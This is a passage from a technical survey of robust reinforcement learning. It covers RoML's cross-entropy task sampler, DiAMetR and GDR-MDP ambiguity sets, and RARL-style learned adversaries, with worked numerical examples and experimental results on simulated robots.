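RoML's sampler comes from rare-event simulation. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) estimates the probability that the shortest path through a small network with random link lengths exceeds a limit, which is about 13 in a million. Plain simulation needed 100 million samples and 6,350 seconds to get within a relative error of 3%. The cross-entropy method used five rounds of 1,000 samples to find a distribution that produces long paths, then drew 100,000 samples from it and reached the same accuracy in about three seconds.

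For RoML, the designer chooses a family of task distributions $D_\phi$ that contains the original one, $D_{\phi_0}$. The best member of the family is the one closest, in KL divergence, to the original distribution restricted to its tail. Finding it is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to the tail tasks:

$$\phi^*=\arg\max_{\phi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D_\phi}\big[w(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{V_\tau\le q_\alpha\}\,\log D_{\phi'}(\tau)\big],\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{D_{\phi_0}(\tau)}{D_\phi(\tau)}.$$

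The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for tail tasks and 0 for the rest. The *importance weights* $w$ correct for the fact that the tasks come from the current sampler, which already favours hard ones. Each round of RoML has these steps:

1. Draw a share $\nu$ of the batch from the original distribution and the rest from $D_\phi$.
2. Run the policy once on each task and train on the whole batch.
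3. Use the weighted returns to estimate $q_\alpha$, the return below which the worst share $\alpha$ of the *original* distribution lies.
4. Find $q_\beta$, the return below which a share $\beta$ of the current batch lies.
5. Refit $\phi$, with the weights, to the tasks whose returns do not exceed the larger of $q_\alpha$ and $q_\beta$.

The share $\beta$ is set larger than $\alpha$, usually to 0.2. A random batch contains too few tasks from the worst 1% or 5% for a reliable fit, so the sampler starts with the worst 20% and approaches the tail in stages. Once the share of the batch in the original tail exceeds $\beta$, $q_\alpha$ becomes the larger threshold and the sampler stops moving towards harder tasks.

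The network in the tutorial stays the same from round to round, but a policy keeps changing, so Greenberg's software package *The Cross Entropy Method* (2022) re-estimates the threshold repeatedly. The share $\nu$ also helps, because if the sampler stopped drawing light robots altogether, there would be no way to detect that the policy had become worse at controlling them.

### One update of a one-parameter sampler

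Let the task be the amount of rain on a bridge. Rain follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, and heavier rain always gives lower returns. Let $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.2$ and $\nu=0$. After some training the sampler has a mean of 0.2, so a task with rain $x$ has the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{0.2}{0.1}\,e^{-x\,(1/0.1-1/0.2)}=2e^{-5x}.$$

A batch of ten tasks might look like this, with the hardest first:

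| Rain | Weight | Share of the original distribution, added up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| 0.38 | 0.30 | 4.0% |
| 0.28 | 0.49 | 8.9% |
| 0.21 | 0.70 | 16% |
| Six tasks from 0.16 down to 0.01 | 8.38 | 100% |

The threshold for $\beta$ would keep the two hardest tasks. The sum of the weights passes 5% only at the third, so $q_\alpha$ is the larger threshold and the update uses three tasks. For an exponential distribution, the best fit is simply their weighted average, as de Boer and colleagues show:

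$$\frac{0.10\times0.60+0.30\times0.38+0.49\times0.28}{0.10+0.30+0.49}\approx0.35.$$

The next batch comes from an exponential distribution with mean 0.35. The ideal mean is 0.40, the average rain in the true worst 5%. Without weights, the algorithm could not locate the original tail, and refitting the sampler to the worst 20% of every batch would multiply the mean by about 2.6 each round, without limit.

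Even the ideal sampler only approximates the tail. The worst 5% of tasks begins at a rain of 0.30, and an exponential distribution with mean 0.40 exceeds that only 47% of the time, which is over nine times as often as at the start but well short of the twentyfold gain from perfect tail sampling. RoML trains on the whole batch without weights, so the other 53% of tasks also affect the policy. The tail tasks it draws are also too extreme, with an average rain of 0.70 instead of 0.40. RoML therefore does not optimise CVaR exactly, and the results on bias and variance apply to a sampler that it only approaches.

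CeSoR, the earlier method from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, also applies importance weights in the policy update, clipped to between 1/5 and 5 for stability. RoML leaves these weights out, which makes it easier to combine with existing algorithms because only the choice of training tasks changes.

### Training on the successes too

A test of CeSoR shows another benefit of keeping the whole batch. An agent in a maze can take a short path where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a payment averaging 32 points, twice the value of reaching the goal. A longer path requires no payment. A standard CVaR method with $\alpha=0.05$ took the long path in up to half of its training episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%, so it did not learn from them. The worst episodes usually all had the same return, because the agent had reached neither the guard nor the goal.

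A larger batch doesn't solve this. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if a quarter of the episodes tie for the lowest return and each update uses 400 episodes, the chance that a better episode enters the filter during a million updates is less than one in ten million.

Oversampling expensive guards failed in the same way when the filter was kept. Lowering $\alpha$ gradually without the sampler taught the agent the short path. Only CeSoR, which combines the two, learned the long path. RoML never filters, so it needs no schedule for $\alpha$. The policy trains mostly on hard tasks and can learn from whatever works on them.

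### Rain on the bridge

Greenberg and colleagues tested both methods on Khazad Dum, the navigation problem with a slippery bridge and a longer, safe route. Rain intensity follows the exponential distribution from the example. On the bridge, rain adds noise to the agent's movements and a direct cost of three times its intensity. Even in the mildest of the worst 1% of tasks, this direct cost is about 1.4, while wandering for a whole episode of 32 steps costs at most 1. The safe route is therefore clearly better for $\alpha=0.01$, though crossing the bridge is attractive in average weather. The agent has four episodes per task and has to infer the weather from what happens.

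Both methods were built on VariBAD, a meta-reinforcement learning algorithm that condenses the history so far into a belief about the current task. Both avoided the bridge, which VariBAD alone did not, and both had better tail returns than VariBAD. RoML learned much faster than CVaR-ML, as expected from the variance argument, and its average return was competitive with VariBAD's.

The sampler drew heavy rain mostly in the first half of training. Once the policy avoided the bridge, rain no longer affected the return, and the sampler drifted back to the original distribution.

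### Running and walking robots

The larger experiments used three simulated bodies in MuJoCo, the half-cheetah, a humanoid and an ant. In some environments the target speed or location varied, in others the body mass (from half to twice the normal value) or the mass, head size and damping together. Three more varied ten randomly chosen physical properties of the half-cheetah. RoML ran on top of VariBAD in all 12 environments, and on top of PEARL, another meta-reinforcement learning algorithm, in the six with the half-cheetah. Each comparison used $\alpha=0.05$, 30 training runs and 1,000 test tasks, and RoML kept the settings of the original algorithm. A selection of the returns:

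| Environment and original algorithm | Tail: original | Tail: RoML | Average: original | Average: RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed (VariBAD) | −202 | −184 | −82 | −95 |
| HalfCheetah, mass (VariBAD) | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| HalfCheetah, ten properties, set b (VariBAD) | 1,536 | 1,697 | 1,984 | 1,950 |
| Humanoid, mass (VariBAD) | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Ant, three properties (VariBAD) | 1,365 | 1,368 | 1,476 | 1,472 |
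| HalfCheetah, mass (PEARL) | 1,115 | 1,186 | 1,726 | 1,553 |
| HalfCheetah, three properties (PEARL) | 800 | 808 | 1,655 | 1,437 |

RoML improved the tail in all 18 comparisons. If it had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all 18 would favour it about once in 260,000 times, so the direction of the effect is convincing. The largest gains are around 10 to 17%, but three are smaller than the reported spread between training runs, including one from 1,140 to 1,141.

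The average rose slightly in five comparisons. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that training on hard tasks may also help with the others. In the other 13 comparisons the average fell, usually by less than 5%, though with PEARL it sometimes fell much more. In the last row of the table, the policy gained 8 points in the tail but lost 218 on average.

The humanoid trained with RoML learned to lean forward when its body was heavy and let gravity pull it along. When ten properties varied, the sampler concentrated on the ones that affected the return most. It did the same when Greenberg and colleagues applied RoML to fitting sine waves with MAML, quickly moving to high amplitudes and slightly higher frequencies but not shifting the phase. The tail loss was lower than with either MAML or CVaR-ML.

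### Why CVaR-ML failed on the half-cheetah

CVaR-ML failed in all six half-cheetah environments. With varying mass, its tail return was 38, compared with 1,072 for VariBAD and 1,259 for RoML. Its average return was only 113, so it had hardly learned to run at all, rather than sacrificing easy tasks for hard ones. Longer training did not help, which suggests that a shortage of data was not the only problem.

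Greenberg and colleagues mention the smaller effective batch as a possible explanation but do not test it. There are at least two other possible explanations. First, CVaR-ML filters from the first update, when the policy cannot yet run on any task, whereas EPOpt needed a period of unfiltered training first. Second, with one run per task, the filter discards the successes on hard tasks. Testing several runs per task, a larger batch and a delayed filter separately would show which of these matters.

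The two outside baselines, CeSoR and PAIRED, also did badly. With varying mass, CeSoR had a tail return of 902, and PAIRED, which trains an adversary to design environments where the policy has high regret, had 438. When the target speed varied, CeSoR scored −2,606 against VariBAD's −202. These are weak comparisons, because CeSoR ran on top of plain PPO rather than a meta-reinforcement learning algorithm, and both methods kept settings chosen for other problems. The results show that neither method transfers easily to this setting, but not how RoML compares with a well-adapted baseline.

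A further test replaced the cross-entropy sampler with a naive one, which drew 100 tasks at random, picked the five with the lowest returns and trained on those for the rest of the run. On four half-cheetah environments, its tail returns were about the same as VariBAD's or lower, and always below RoML's. But the naive sampler chose its tasks before the policy had learned anything, and Greenberg and colleagues observe that in some environments hard tasks can't be distinguished from easy ones until the policy has basic skills. The test shows that a sampler that picks tasks by their returns has to keep adjusting, but not whether a fixed sampler designed to favour heavy bodies would have done as well as RoML.

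### What the designer has to know in advance

RoML needs control over which tasks are sampled during training. A simulator provides that control, and a company training a driving system in the physical world can at least choose the roads and the hours. A fixed set of recorded drives may contain too few examples of hard conditions to oversample.

The designer also has to know the original task distribution, because the weights depend on it. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the sampler concentrates on the worst 5% of the wrong distribution. CVaR is robust to some error of this kind, but only up to a factor of $1/\alpha$ in each task's probability.

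RoML's most restrictive assumption is its choice of the family $D_\phi$. For body mass, Greenberg and colleagues rescaled the range to run from 0 to 1 and used the distributions $\mathrm{Beta}(2\phi,\,2-2\phi)$. The distribution is uniform at $\phi=0.5$. Larger values favour heavy bodies and smaller values favour light ones, but no value favours both. If the policy did equally badly at the two extremes, the best fit would be $\phi=0.5$, and RoML would sample uniformly, as if all tasks were equally hard. A Beta distribution with two free parameters can peak at both ends, which would solve this case, but it would need more data per update.

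When tasks varied in several properties, the experiments sampled each property from its own independent distribution. Such a sampler can concentrate on one combination, such as heavy bodies with strong damping. But if the hard tasks were heavy bodies with weak damping and light bodies with strong damping, the sampler could not favour both combinations without drawing the other two just as often.

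Some tasks have no natural ordering. In image classification, for example, knowing that one set of five classes is hard does little to help predict which other sets are hard. RoML would first need a way to place similar sets close together, which Greenberg and colleagues leave to future work.

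## DiAMetR and GDR-MDP: limiting how pessimistic the policy becomes

EPOpt, DRATS and RoML each have a setting, $\alpha$ or $\beta$, that determines how much the hard tasks count, and the designer must choose it before training. The right value depends on how far the deployment tasks differ from the training tasks, which the designer usually does not know. No single $\alpha$ was best in every test environment for the quadruped policies in the first section.

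A larger ambiguity set protects against more shifts, but the policy then has to prepare for a harsher worst case and may give up return on ordinary tasks. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, give the example of a self-driving car that treats every other driver as aggressive, whatever that driver has just done. The car waits until the road is clear and blocks traffic.

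### What too large a set costs

In meta-reinforcement learning, pessimism can make a policy search for longer. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) analyses a robot that has to find a hidden target. Until it finds the target, the robot ends each episode at place $g$ with probability $\pi(g)$, so a target at $g$ takes $1/\pi(g)$ episodes to find on average. In later episodes, it goes straight back to the target. If the target is at $g$ with probability $q(g)$, the average search time is $\sum_g q(g)/\pi(g)$, which is lowest when $\pi(g)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{q(g)}$.

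Suppose there are 100 places, ten of them near the start, and only 1% of the training targets are among the 90 distant ones. An ambiguity set that lets the adversary move 9% of the probability raises the distant share to 10%, and one that allows 49% raises it to 50%. The average search times, in episodes, are:

| Distant share the robot prepares for | Actual share 1% | Actual share 10% | Actual share 50% |
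|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no robustness) | 17 | 51 | 201 |
| 10% | 22 | 36 | 100 |
| 50% | 41 | 48 | 80 |

The most robust of these searches cuts the time under the largest shift by 60%, but more than doubles it when nothing has changed.

Ajay and colleagues derive the loss from a wrong choice. With $N_0$ near and $N_1$ distant places, preparing for a distant share $b$ when the actual share is $a$ costs an additional

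$$\Big(c+\frac1c-2\Big)\sqrt{a(1-a)\,N_0N_1},\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}}.$$

For $a=0.1$ and $b=0.5$, $c$ is 1/3 and the loss is 12 additional episodes, the difference between 48 and 36 in the table. The loss depends on the ratio between the actual odds of a distant target and the odds the robot prepared for, and it is the same whether the robot overestimates or underestimates the odds by a given factor. A set of policies for several shares therefore keeps the loss small if the ratio between the odds of neighbouring shares is small enough. For this reason, DiAMetR trains such a set and chooses among the policies after deployment.

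### Imagining tasks outside the training range

Reweighting the training tasks, as CVaR does, cannot prepare a robot for a target farther away than any in training. DiAMetR can also generate new tasks, using a *variational autoencoder*. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses data into a short vector $z$ while the other reconstructs the data from it. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train an ordinary adaptive policy on the training tasks and store its experience.
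2. Fit the autoencoder to this experience. The encoder turns a recorded run into $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ into a reward function or a model of the dynamics. Fitting also pushes the values of $z$ for the training tasks towards a standard bell curve $p(z)$.
3. For a limit $\epsilon$, start a new policy and an adversary $q(z)$, a bell curve with adjustable mean and width.
4. Alternate between training the policy on tasks decoded from $q$ and changing $q$ so that the policy's return falls.
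5. Do the same for each larger value of $\epsilon$.

The adversary minimises the return plus a penalty for moving away from the training distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[\text{return}]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\gamma\,(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\epsilon)\},$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size. While the divergence is above $\epsilon$, the price $\lambda$ rises and pulls $q$ back. Once the divergence is below $\epsilon$, the price falls and the adversary can move further.

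This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in DRATS. It becomes very large if $q$ gives almost no probability to tasks that are common in training, so the adversary can add new tasks but has to keep the common ones. With a one-dimensional $z$, a limit of 0.1 lets the adversary widen the bell curve by a factor of about 1.4, and a limit of 0.8 by about 3.5.

The decoder has to extrapolate, so Ajay and colleagues build knowledge about the tasks into it. For hidden targets, the decoder converts $z$ into a location, then computes a reward that falls with distance from it. For wind, it adds a term proportional to $z$ to the robot's next state. With larger limits, the imagined targets spread well beyond the training area, as intended. A standard autoencoder without this structure gave worse results on the shifted tasks. The method's ability to go beyond the training range therefore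 depends partly on the designer knowing what kind of change to expect. For example, there is no particular reason to expect a decoder trained on dry floors to extrapolate to realistic ice.

When the training set contains the relevant tasks but too few of them, DiAMetR does not use the autoencoder. Instead, the adversary reweights a list of 200 tasks under the same kind of limit.

### One deployment under a moderate shift

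A simulated ant trained on targets up to 0.5 units from its start, in any direction. At the new site, every target is between 0.55 and 0.6 units away. The ant gets no reward until it comes close to the target, and it has two episodes of 200 steps to find each target. The ordinary policy searches mostly inside the training area. The policy for the largest $\epsilon$ searches so widely that it often runs out of time, while the policy for a medium $\epsilon$ reaches the right distance without going much beyond it.

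DiAMetR treats choosing a policy as a *bandit problem*, in which each trial of an option gives a noisy measurement of its value. Here, a trial means running a policy for both episodes on one new target. *Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over each policy's value, draws a number from each distribution and runs the policy with the highest number. Suppose that after ten trials each, the ordinary policy has found two targets, the medium one eight and the widest one five (invented numbers). If every success rate was equally plausible at the start, Thompson sampling now picks the medium policy about 90% of the time. Otherwise it tries one of the other two, in case their early results were unlucky.

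Ajay and colleagues describe the rule differently, with each policy's chance of selection proportional to its estimated average reward. Taken literally, this means a policy with half the best policy's reward would keep getting half as many trials, so the rule would not converge to the best policy, although they say it does. They also tried using the cross-entropy method to choose among policies on a simpler robot, with similar results.

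The experiments allowed 250 trials for selecting a policy, which is 100,000 simulation steps for the ant. For a simple point robot, the selection took 30,000 steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needed more than a million steps to learn the test tasks, even after training on the original tasks. After the selection, the robot can keep the chosen policy, which explores in the first episode on each new target and uses what it found in the second.

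This is easy in simulation, but a physical robot would have to run the unsuitable policies too, including any that make it fall. It would also need a reward signal at the site and a task distribution that stays the same long enough to make the selection worthwhile. A robot that gets only one chance at one task cannot try several policies and select the best.

### How far beyond training DiAMetR worked

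The main experiments used four simulated environments. In these tests, most of the shifted distributions lay entirely outside the training range:

| Environment | What varies | Training range | Farthest test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant navigation | Distance to target | 0–0.5 | 0.65–0.7 |
| Navigation in wind | Wind strength | 0–0.05 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Finding an object with a gripper | Distance to object | 0–0.1 | 0.18–0.2 |
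| Pushing a block | Distance to target | 0–0.5 | 0.9–1.0 |

A second set of tests used training distributions in which the distant tasks were possible but rare. For the ant, less than 1% of training targets were 0.65 to 0.7 away, so a list of 200 tasks would contain about two.

Ajay and colleagues compared DiAMetR with VariBAD, HyperX and RL². HyperX rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, and RL² is a recurrent network that adapts by processing its history. DiAMetR used RL² to train its own policies. It matched or beat all three baselines on the training distribution and beat them under shift. All four methods performed worse as the shift grew, but DiAMetR declined more slowly. The paper reports these results as graphs rather than a table of returns, averaged over four training runs.

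The DiAMetR paper also fine-tuned the baselines on 250 trials from each test distribution, so that every method had the same amount of new data. This hardly changed the baselines, which is unsurprising because they had already trained on 37,500 trials. The comparison does not equalise the total amount of training. DiAMetR trained policies for nine values of $\epsilon$, at 15.2 million steps for each ant policy, or about 137 million steps in total. Another baseline, a single RL² policy trained on a wider range of targets, would have shown how much the adversary adds beyond widening the range.

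DiAMetR's comparisons support choosing $\epsilon$ after deployment. In the four main environments, adaptive selection did better than a medium $\epsilon$ fixed in advance, and the largest $\epsilon$ did badly when the shift was small. But when the ant received a reward at every step for being closer to the target, the medium $\epsilon$ did about as well as adaptive selection, and DiAMetR's lead over the baselines shrank. This reward guides the ant towards the target, so the ant loses less by preparing for too large an area.

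The shape of the ambiguity sets also matters. Ajay and colleagues tested a variant in which each policy trains mainly on tasks outside the previous policy's range, so that it searches a ring instead of a whole disc. In tests with a point robot, this variant beat the standard version when all the targets lay in one ring, succeeding almost every time. When the targets were spread over the whole disc, it did no better than RL², and the standard version was best. A designer who plans to choose among policies at deployment therefore still has to decide which kinds of shift those policies should cover.

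More values of $\epsilon$ would allow a closer match but require more memory in training and more trials to choose among the policies. Training the policies is easier to justify if the same set serves many sites.

### GDR-MDP: doubting the agent's guess about its task

GDR-MDP (group distributionally robust Markov decision process) applies the worst case during the episode. The agent is not told its task but keeps a *belief*, a probability for each group of tasks, which it updates from evidence. For example, a robot with a damaged leg might assign 70% to a failed knee and 30% to a failed hip. It may fall if it trusts this estimate completely and is wrong, but it may hardly move if it ignores the estimate and prepares for the worst leg failure.

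The model has two levels. At the start of an episode, the environment draws a group $z$ and then a task $m$ from that group, with probability $\mu_z(m)$. The groups are known in advance, as in group DRO, but the agent has to infer which one it faces. After each observation, it multiplies every group's probability by the likelihood of that observation in the group and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because the likelihoods may be wrong, Xu and colleagues surround the belief $b$ with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{C}(b)$, in which an adversary can move up to a share $\xi$ of the probability between groups. The best value the agent can guarantee from state $s$ then satisfies

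$$V(b,s)=\max_\pi\min_{\hat b\in\mathcal{C}(b)}\sum_z\hat b(z)\sum_m\mu_z(m)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r_m(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_m(s'\mid s,a)\,V(b',s')\Big],$$

where $r_m$ and $P_m$ are the rewards and transition probabilities of task $m$, $b'$ is the updated belief and $\gamma$ is now the discount on future rewards. The adversary chooses $\hat b$ afresh at every step, independently of its earlier choices. This makes it possible to calculate values step by step, and Xu and colleagues prove that repeated application of the equation converges to a single solution. But an adversary with this freedom is at least as strong as one that has to keep to the same mistake, so the assumption can bring back some of the pessimism.

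### Why groups weaken the adversary

Xu and colleagues give an example with two tasks and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 5 in both tasks, while the risky one gives 22 in task 1 and 0 in task 2. Task 1 comes up 80% of the time in group A and never in group B. The agent assigns equal probability to the two groups, and $\xi=0.2$.

| What the adversary can choose | Lowest chance of task 1 | Worst-case value of the risky action | Better action |
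|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 8.80 | Risky |
| The belief over groups, within 0.2 | 24% | 5.28 | Risky |
| The belief over tasks, within 0.2 | 20% | 4.40 | Safe |
| Any group or any task | 0% | 0 | Safe |

Moving 20% of the probability from group A to group B reduces the chance of task 1 by only 16 percentage points, because group A also contains task 2. In general, shifting a share $\xi$ between groups never shifts more than $\xi$ between tasks, so the group adversary's options are a subset of the task adversary's. For every policy, the worst-case value with uncertainty over groups is therefore at least as high as with the same $\xi$ over tasks. This group-level worst-case value is also at least as high as the value in the worst single group, which is no lower than the value in the worst single task.

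The theorem compares values that assume different adversaries, so it does not show that the resulting policy gets a higher return. The group version looks better because its adversary can do less. If the true chance of task 1 were 20%, the risky action would return 4.40 on average and the safe one would be better. The improvement is real only if the proportions within each group are right, so that the excluded cases cannot occur. The choice of $\xi$ also matters, since raising it from 0.2 to 0.22 lowers the risky action's worst-case value under group uncertainty to 4.93 and makes the agent switch to the safe action.

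### Robots with faulty joints and noisy beliefs

Xu and colleagues train neural policies by perturbing the beliefs in the data. Their versions of two value-based algorithms search for the nearby belief with the lowest predicted value and train towards that value. The PPO version instead reduces the advantage of actions in situations where a small error in the belief would greatly lower the predicted value. Training begins with the exact groups because the network can't reliably identify the worst nearby belief until it has learned to estimate values.

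The experiments used three problems. In HalfCheetah, one of six joints fails and the torso has one of three masses, which makes six groups of three tasks. In LunarLander, a spacecraft's left and right engines may be swapped, and engine power varies. In a football simulator, three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper, and the types of player define the groups.

Training with uncertainty over groups gave higher final returns than training with the same $\xi$ over individual tasks in all three problems. In LunarLander and HalfCheetah, the task version became unstable rather than settling on a cautious policy. With noisy beliefs, the group version was consistently the most robust in football and HalfCheetah. The LunarLander results varied widely between runs, but on average the group version beat a policy trained with exact group information when noise was high, and beat the task version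 when noise was low.

Using the same $\xi$ for both versions gives the task adversary more power, so a fairer test would tune each separately. The HalfCheetah experiment comes close to such a test. The group version became more robust as $\xi$ rose to 0.2, and training became unstable from 0.25. The task version avoided a collapse only at 0.01 and 0.05, and was less robust to noise at every size tested. This supports the use of groups, though instability in training is a different problem from excessive caution. The group version also beat the policy with exact information during training, which hedging against wrong beliefs cannot explain. Xu and colleagues suspect that the perturbations helped it escape a poor solution.

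In these experiments, the software updated the belief from the true group, which it sometimes replaced with a random one, rather than from the robot's movements. This makes the amount of noise easy to control, but a real robot is more likely to make systematic errors, such as repeatedly mistaking a weak knee for a weak hip.

### Trying policies at the site or relying on groups

DiAMetR is better suited to a robot that will do many similar jobs at one site and can tolerate failures at first. Its choice of $\epsilon$ then depends on measured returns instead of the designer's guess. A car approaching its first junction cannot try nine policies, so GDR-MDP fits that case better. GDR-MDP can respond within the episode as the belief changes, but it has no protection against a group missing from the list. For example, if two joints fail at once, moving probability among the six single failures may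 not help.

GDR-MDP also leaves the degree of robustness to the designer. Xu and colleagues tried combinations of settings and chose $\xi=0.2$ for football and HalfCheetah and 0.4 for LunarLander. If policies can be tried at the site, one could train them for several values of $\xi$ and choose among them as DiAMetR does, but neither paper tests this combination.

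## Learned adversaries and regret: RARL, PAIRED and their successors

Most of the methods so far find hard tasks by sampling many and measuring where the policy does badly. This works poorly when a failure needs an unlikely combination of events. For example, a push topples a walking robot only if it comes at the right moment and from the right side. With ten possible pushes at each of 20 moments, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and random samples will rarely include the worst ones. Another approach trains a second neural network, an *adversary*, that chooses the pushes and gets a reward when the policy does badly. Reinforcement learning improves both the adversary and the policy.

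*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) compares random and learned disturbances for a robot arm that has to pick up a block while a second arm interferes. A trained adversary controlling the second arm caused an extra 30% decline in the success rate compared with random movements. It learned, for example, to push the block off the table. A policy trained with an adversary succeeded against this one about half the time, while a policy trained without one succeeded about 30% of the time.

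### RARL: an adversary that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. Higher friction resembles a force opposing motion at the point of contact. An extra kilogram on a robot's back resembles a steady downward push of about 10 newtons, apart from the added inertia. A policy that withstands every push up to a certain strength should therefore also cope with altered friction and mass, even if nobody listed these parameters in advance.

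Their method, RARL, trains two policies. At every time step the *protagonist* $\mu$ chooses the motor commands $a_t$, and the adversary $\nu$ chooses forces $f_t$ on fixed points of the body. Both observe the state $s_t$. The protagonist gets the usual reward and the adversary its negative, so the objective is

$$\max_\mu\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,f_t)\Big].$$

Training alternates between two phases:

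1. Keep the adversary fixed and update the protagonist several times.
2. Keep the protagonist fixed and update the adversary several times.

If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could learn to counter its particular habits and nothing else.

The designer uses knowledge of the robot to choose where the adversary can push it. The adversary pushes the hopper's foot, and the half-cheetah's torso and both feet. With a pendulum on a cart, the adversary learns to push the pole in the direction of travel when the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, so that the pole falls unless the cart speeds up further. A push the other way would do less damage, because the cart could slow down to catch the pole.

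Pinto and colleagues present RARL as another way to train on the worst tail of outcomes, with the adversary's strength replacing the tail fraction $\alpha$. Zero strength gives ordinary training, and more strength corresponds to a smaller tail, but no formula converts the adversary's force into a value of $\alpha$. Pinto and colleagues also warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

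They trained 50 policies per robot with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO. Tested without any disturbance, the RARL policies had the higher average return on the half-cheetah, the hopper, a two-legged walker and a swimmer. The best single policies were closer:

| Robot | Best policy, TRPO | Best policy, RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
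| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |

On the hopper and the swimmer, RARL's average return was higher because fewer training runs went badly, not because its best policy was better. The RARL policies also kept more of their return when the torso mass or the friction differed from training, and when a newly trained adversary pushed them, though this last test resembles their training. The baseline in all these comparisons was a policy trained at one mass and one friction. RARL may also do better than training on random masses or using EPOpt's filter, but the experiments did not include those comparisons.

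### How alternating updates can destabilise a robot

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) examined the stability and convergence of RARL in *linear-quadratic* systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the forces, and all costs are quadratic. Alternating updates can fail even in a one-dimensional system of this type, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

Let $x$ be a robot's distance from its path. The protagonist corrects it by $-kx$ and the adversary pushes by $lx$, so

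$$x_{t+1}=(1-k+l)\,x_t.$$

The protagonist's cost is $x^2$ per step. The adversary earns $x^2$ but pays $\gamma^2$ times the square of its push, so a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker adversary. (This price is a soft version of a limit on the adversary's average power, a device that *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) also uses.)

Take $\gamma=4$ and a cautious protagonist with $k=0.2$. Without an adversary the error shrinks by 20% per step. With $l=0.2$ the push cancels the correction and the error stays where it is. At $x=1$ the adversary then earns 1 per step and pays $16\times0.2^2=0.64$, so its total grows without limit, and a slightly harder push makes the error itself grow. At $k=0.8$, cancelling the correction would cost 10.24 per step and no longer pays. In general the adversary's best total is finite only if

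$$|1-k|\le 1-\frac1\gamma.$$

A starting policy can therefore be perfectly stable on its own and still become unstable as soon as an adversary trains against it.

The second problem arises even from a good start. Let $\gamma^2=1.5$. The equilibrium is $k=1$ and $l=0$, where the protagonist removes the whole error in one step and the adversary does best not to push. Suppose each side trains until it has its best reply to the other. The protagonist's best reply is always $k=1+l$. Each side overcorrects for the other's last move. From $l=0.05$, the protagonist moves to $k=1.05$, the adversary replies with $l=-0.10$, the protagonist with $k=0.90$, and the adversary with $l=0.23$. The next $k$ is 1.23, outside the range where the adversary's total is finite.

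If the protagonist instead takes only a small step after each full reply from the adversary, $k$ moves steadily towards 1, provided it starts between 0.82 and 1.18. RARL alternates phases of a few updates each, which fall between a small step and a full best reply. The length of the phases may therefore matter as much as the strength of the adversary, and with a neural policy there is no inequality to check before training.

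### Controlling the adversary's strength

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) traces the instability of RARL to an adversary that learns faster than the protagonist and then applies disturbances that are too strong. Some later methods add stability conditions from robust control, which require extra tuning and computation. Others let the adversary alter only the robot's own actions. This limits the adversary's influence, but it is better suited to modeling faulty motors than a lasting outside force such as wind. An earlier framework from the same group penalized the squared disturbance with a weight, like $\gamma^2$ above, and adjusted that weight during training. The 2026 method uses the ratio of cost to disturbance instead.

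*LiRA* (2024) adjusts the adversary's strength while a physical robot learns to walk. The robot trained for 160 episodes of up to 30 seconds, about 80 minutes in total. LiRA kept disturbances at the level of ordinary noise for the first half of training and allowed stronger ones later, though their strength fluctuated along the way. EPOpt's unfiltered start serves the same purpose as LiRA's weak early disturbances, but the user has to choose when it ends. Under LiRA's final policy, the robot responded to a strong push by making its joints less stiff and walking with the push.

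A single adversary may also find only one of the robot's weaknesses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of adversaries and updates only the few that currently hurt the policy most. RARL held up fairly well against random noise in the actions, but the group method did better against newly trained adversaries. Updating every adversary in the group produced poor policies, even when they were tested against the most harmful adversary from their own group.

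*Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) separates two errors in adversarial training. The first is excessive optimism. Finding the worst adversary is a hard optimisation problem, so the one that training finds is usually too weak, and the policy looks safer than it is. The second is excessive pessimism, because the set of allowed adversaries may include implausible ones. The paper observes that the two errors do not cancel. A policy can waste effort preparing for impossible disturbances and still be unprepared for an ordinary one that the adversary never found.

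Dong and colleagues search for the worst *distribution* over adversaries instead of a single worst adversary, much as TR-MAML replaced the worst task with weights over tasks. They then maximise a low quantile of the return under that distribution. If the quantile is 10%, the policy's score is the return that it exceeds in nine episodes out of ten. Unlike CVaR, this score does not depend on how bad the remaining tenth is, so a stumble and a broken leg count the same if both fall below the threshold. Dong and colleagues report that their method produces more robust policies than existing methods, and that a version that needs less computation loses little performance.

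### Why low return is the wrong reward for a task generator

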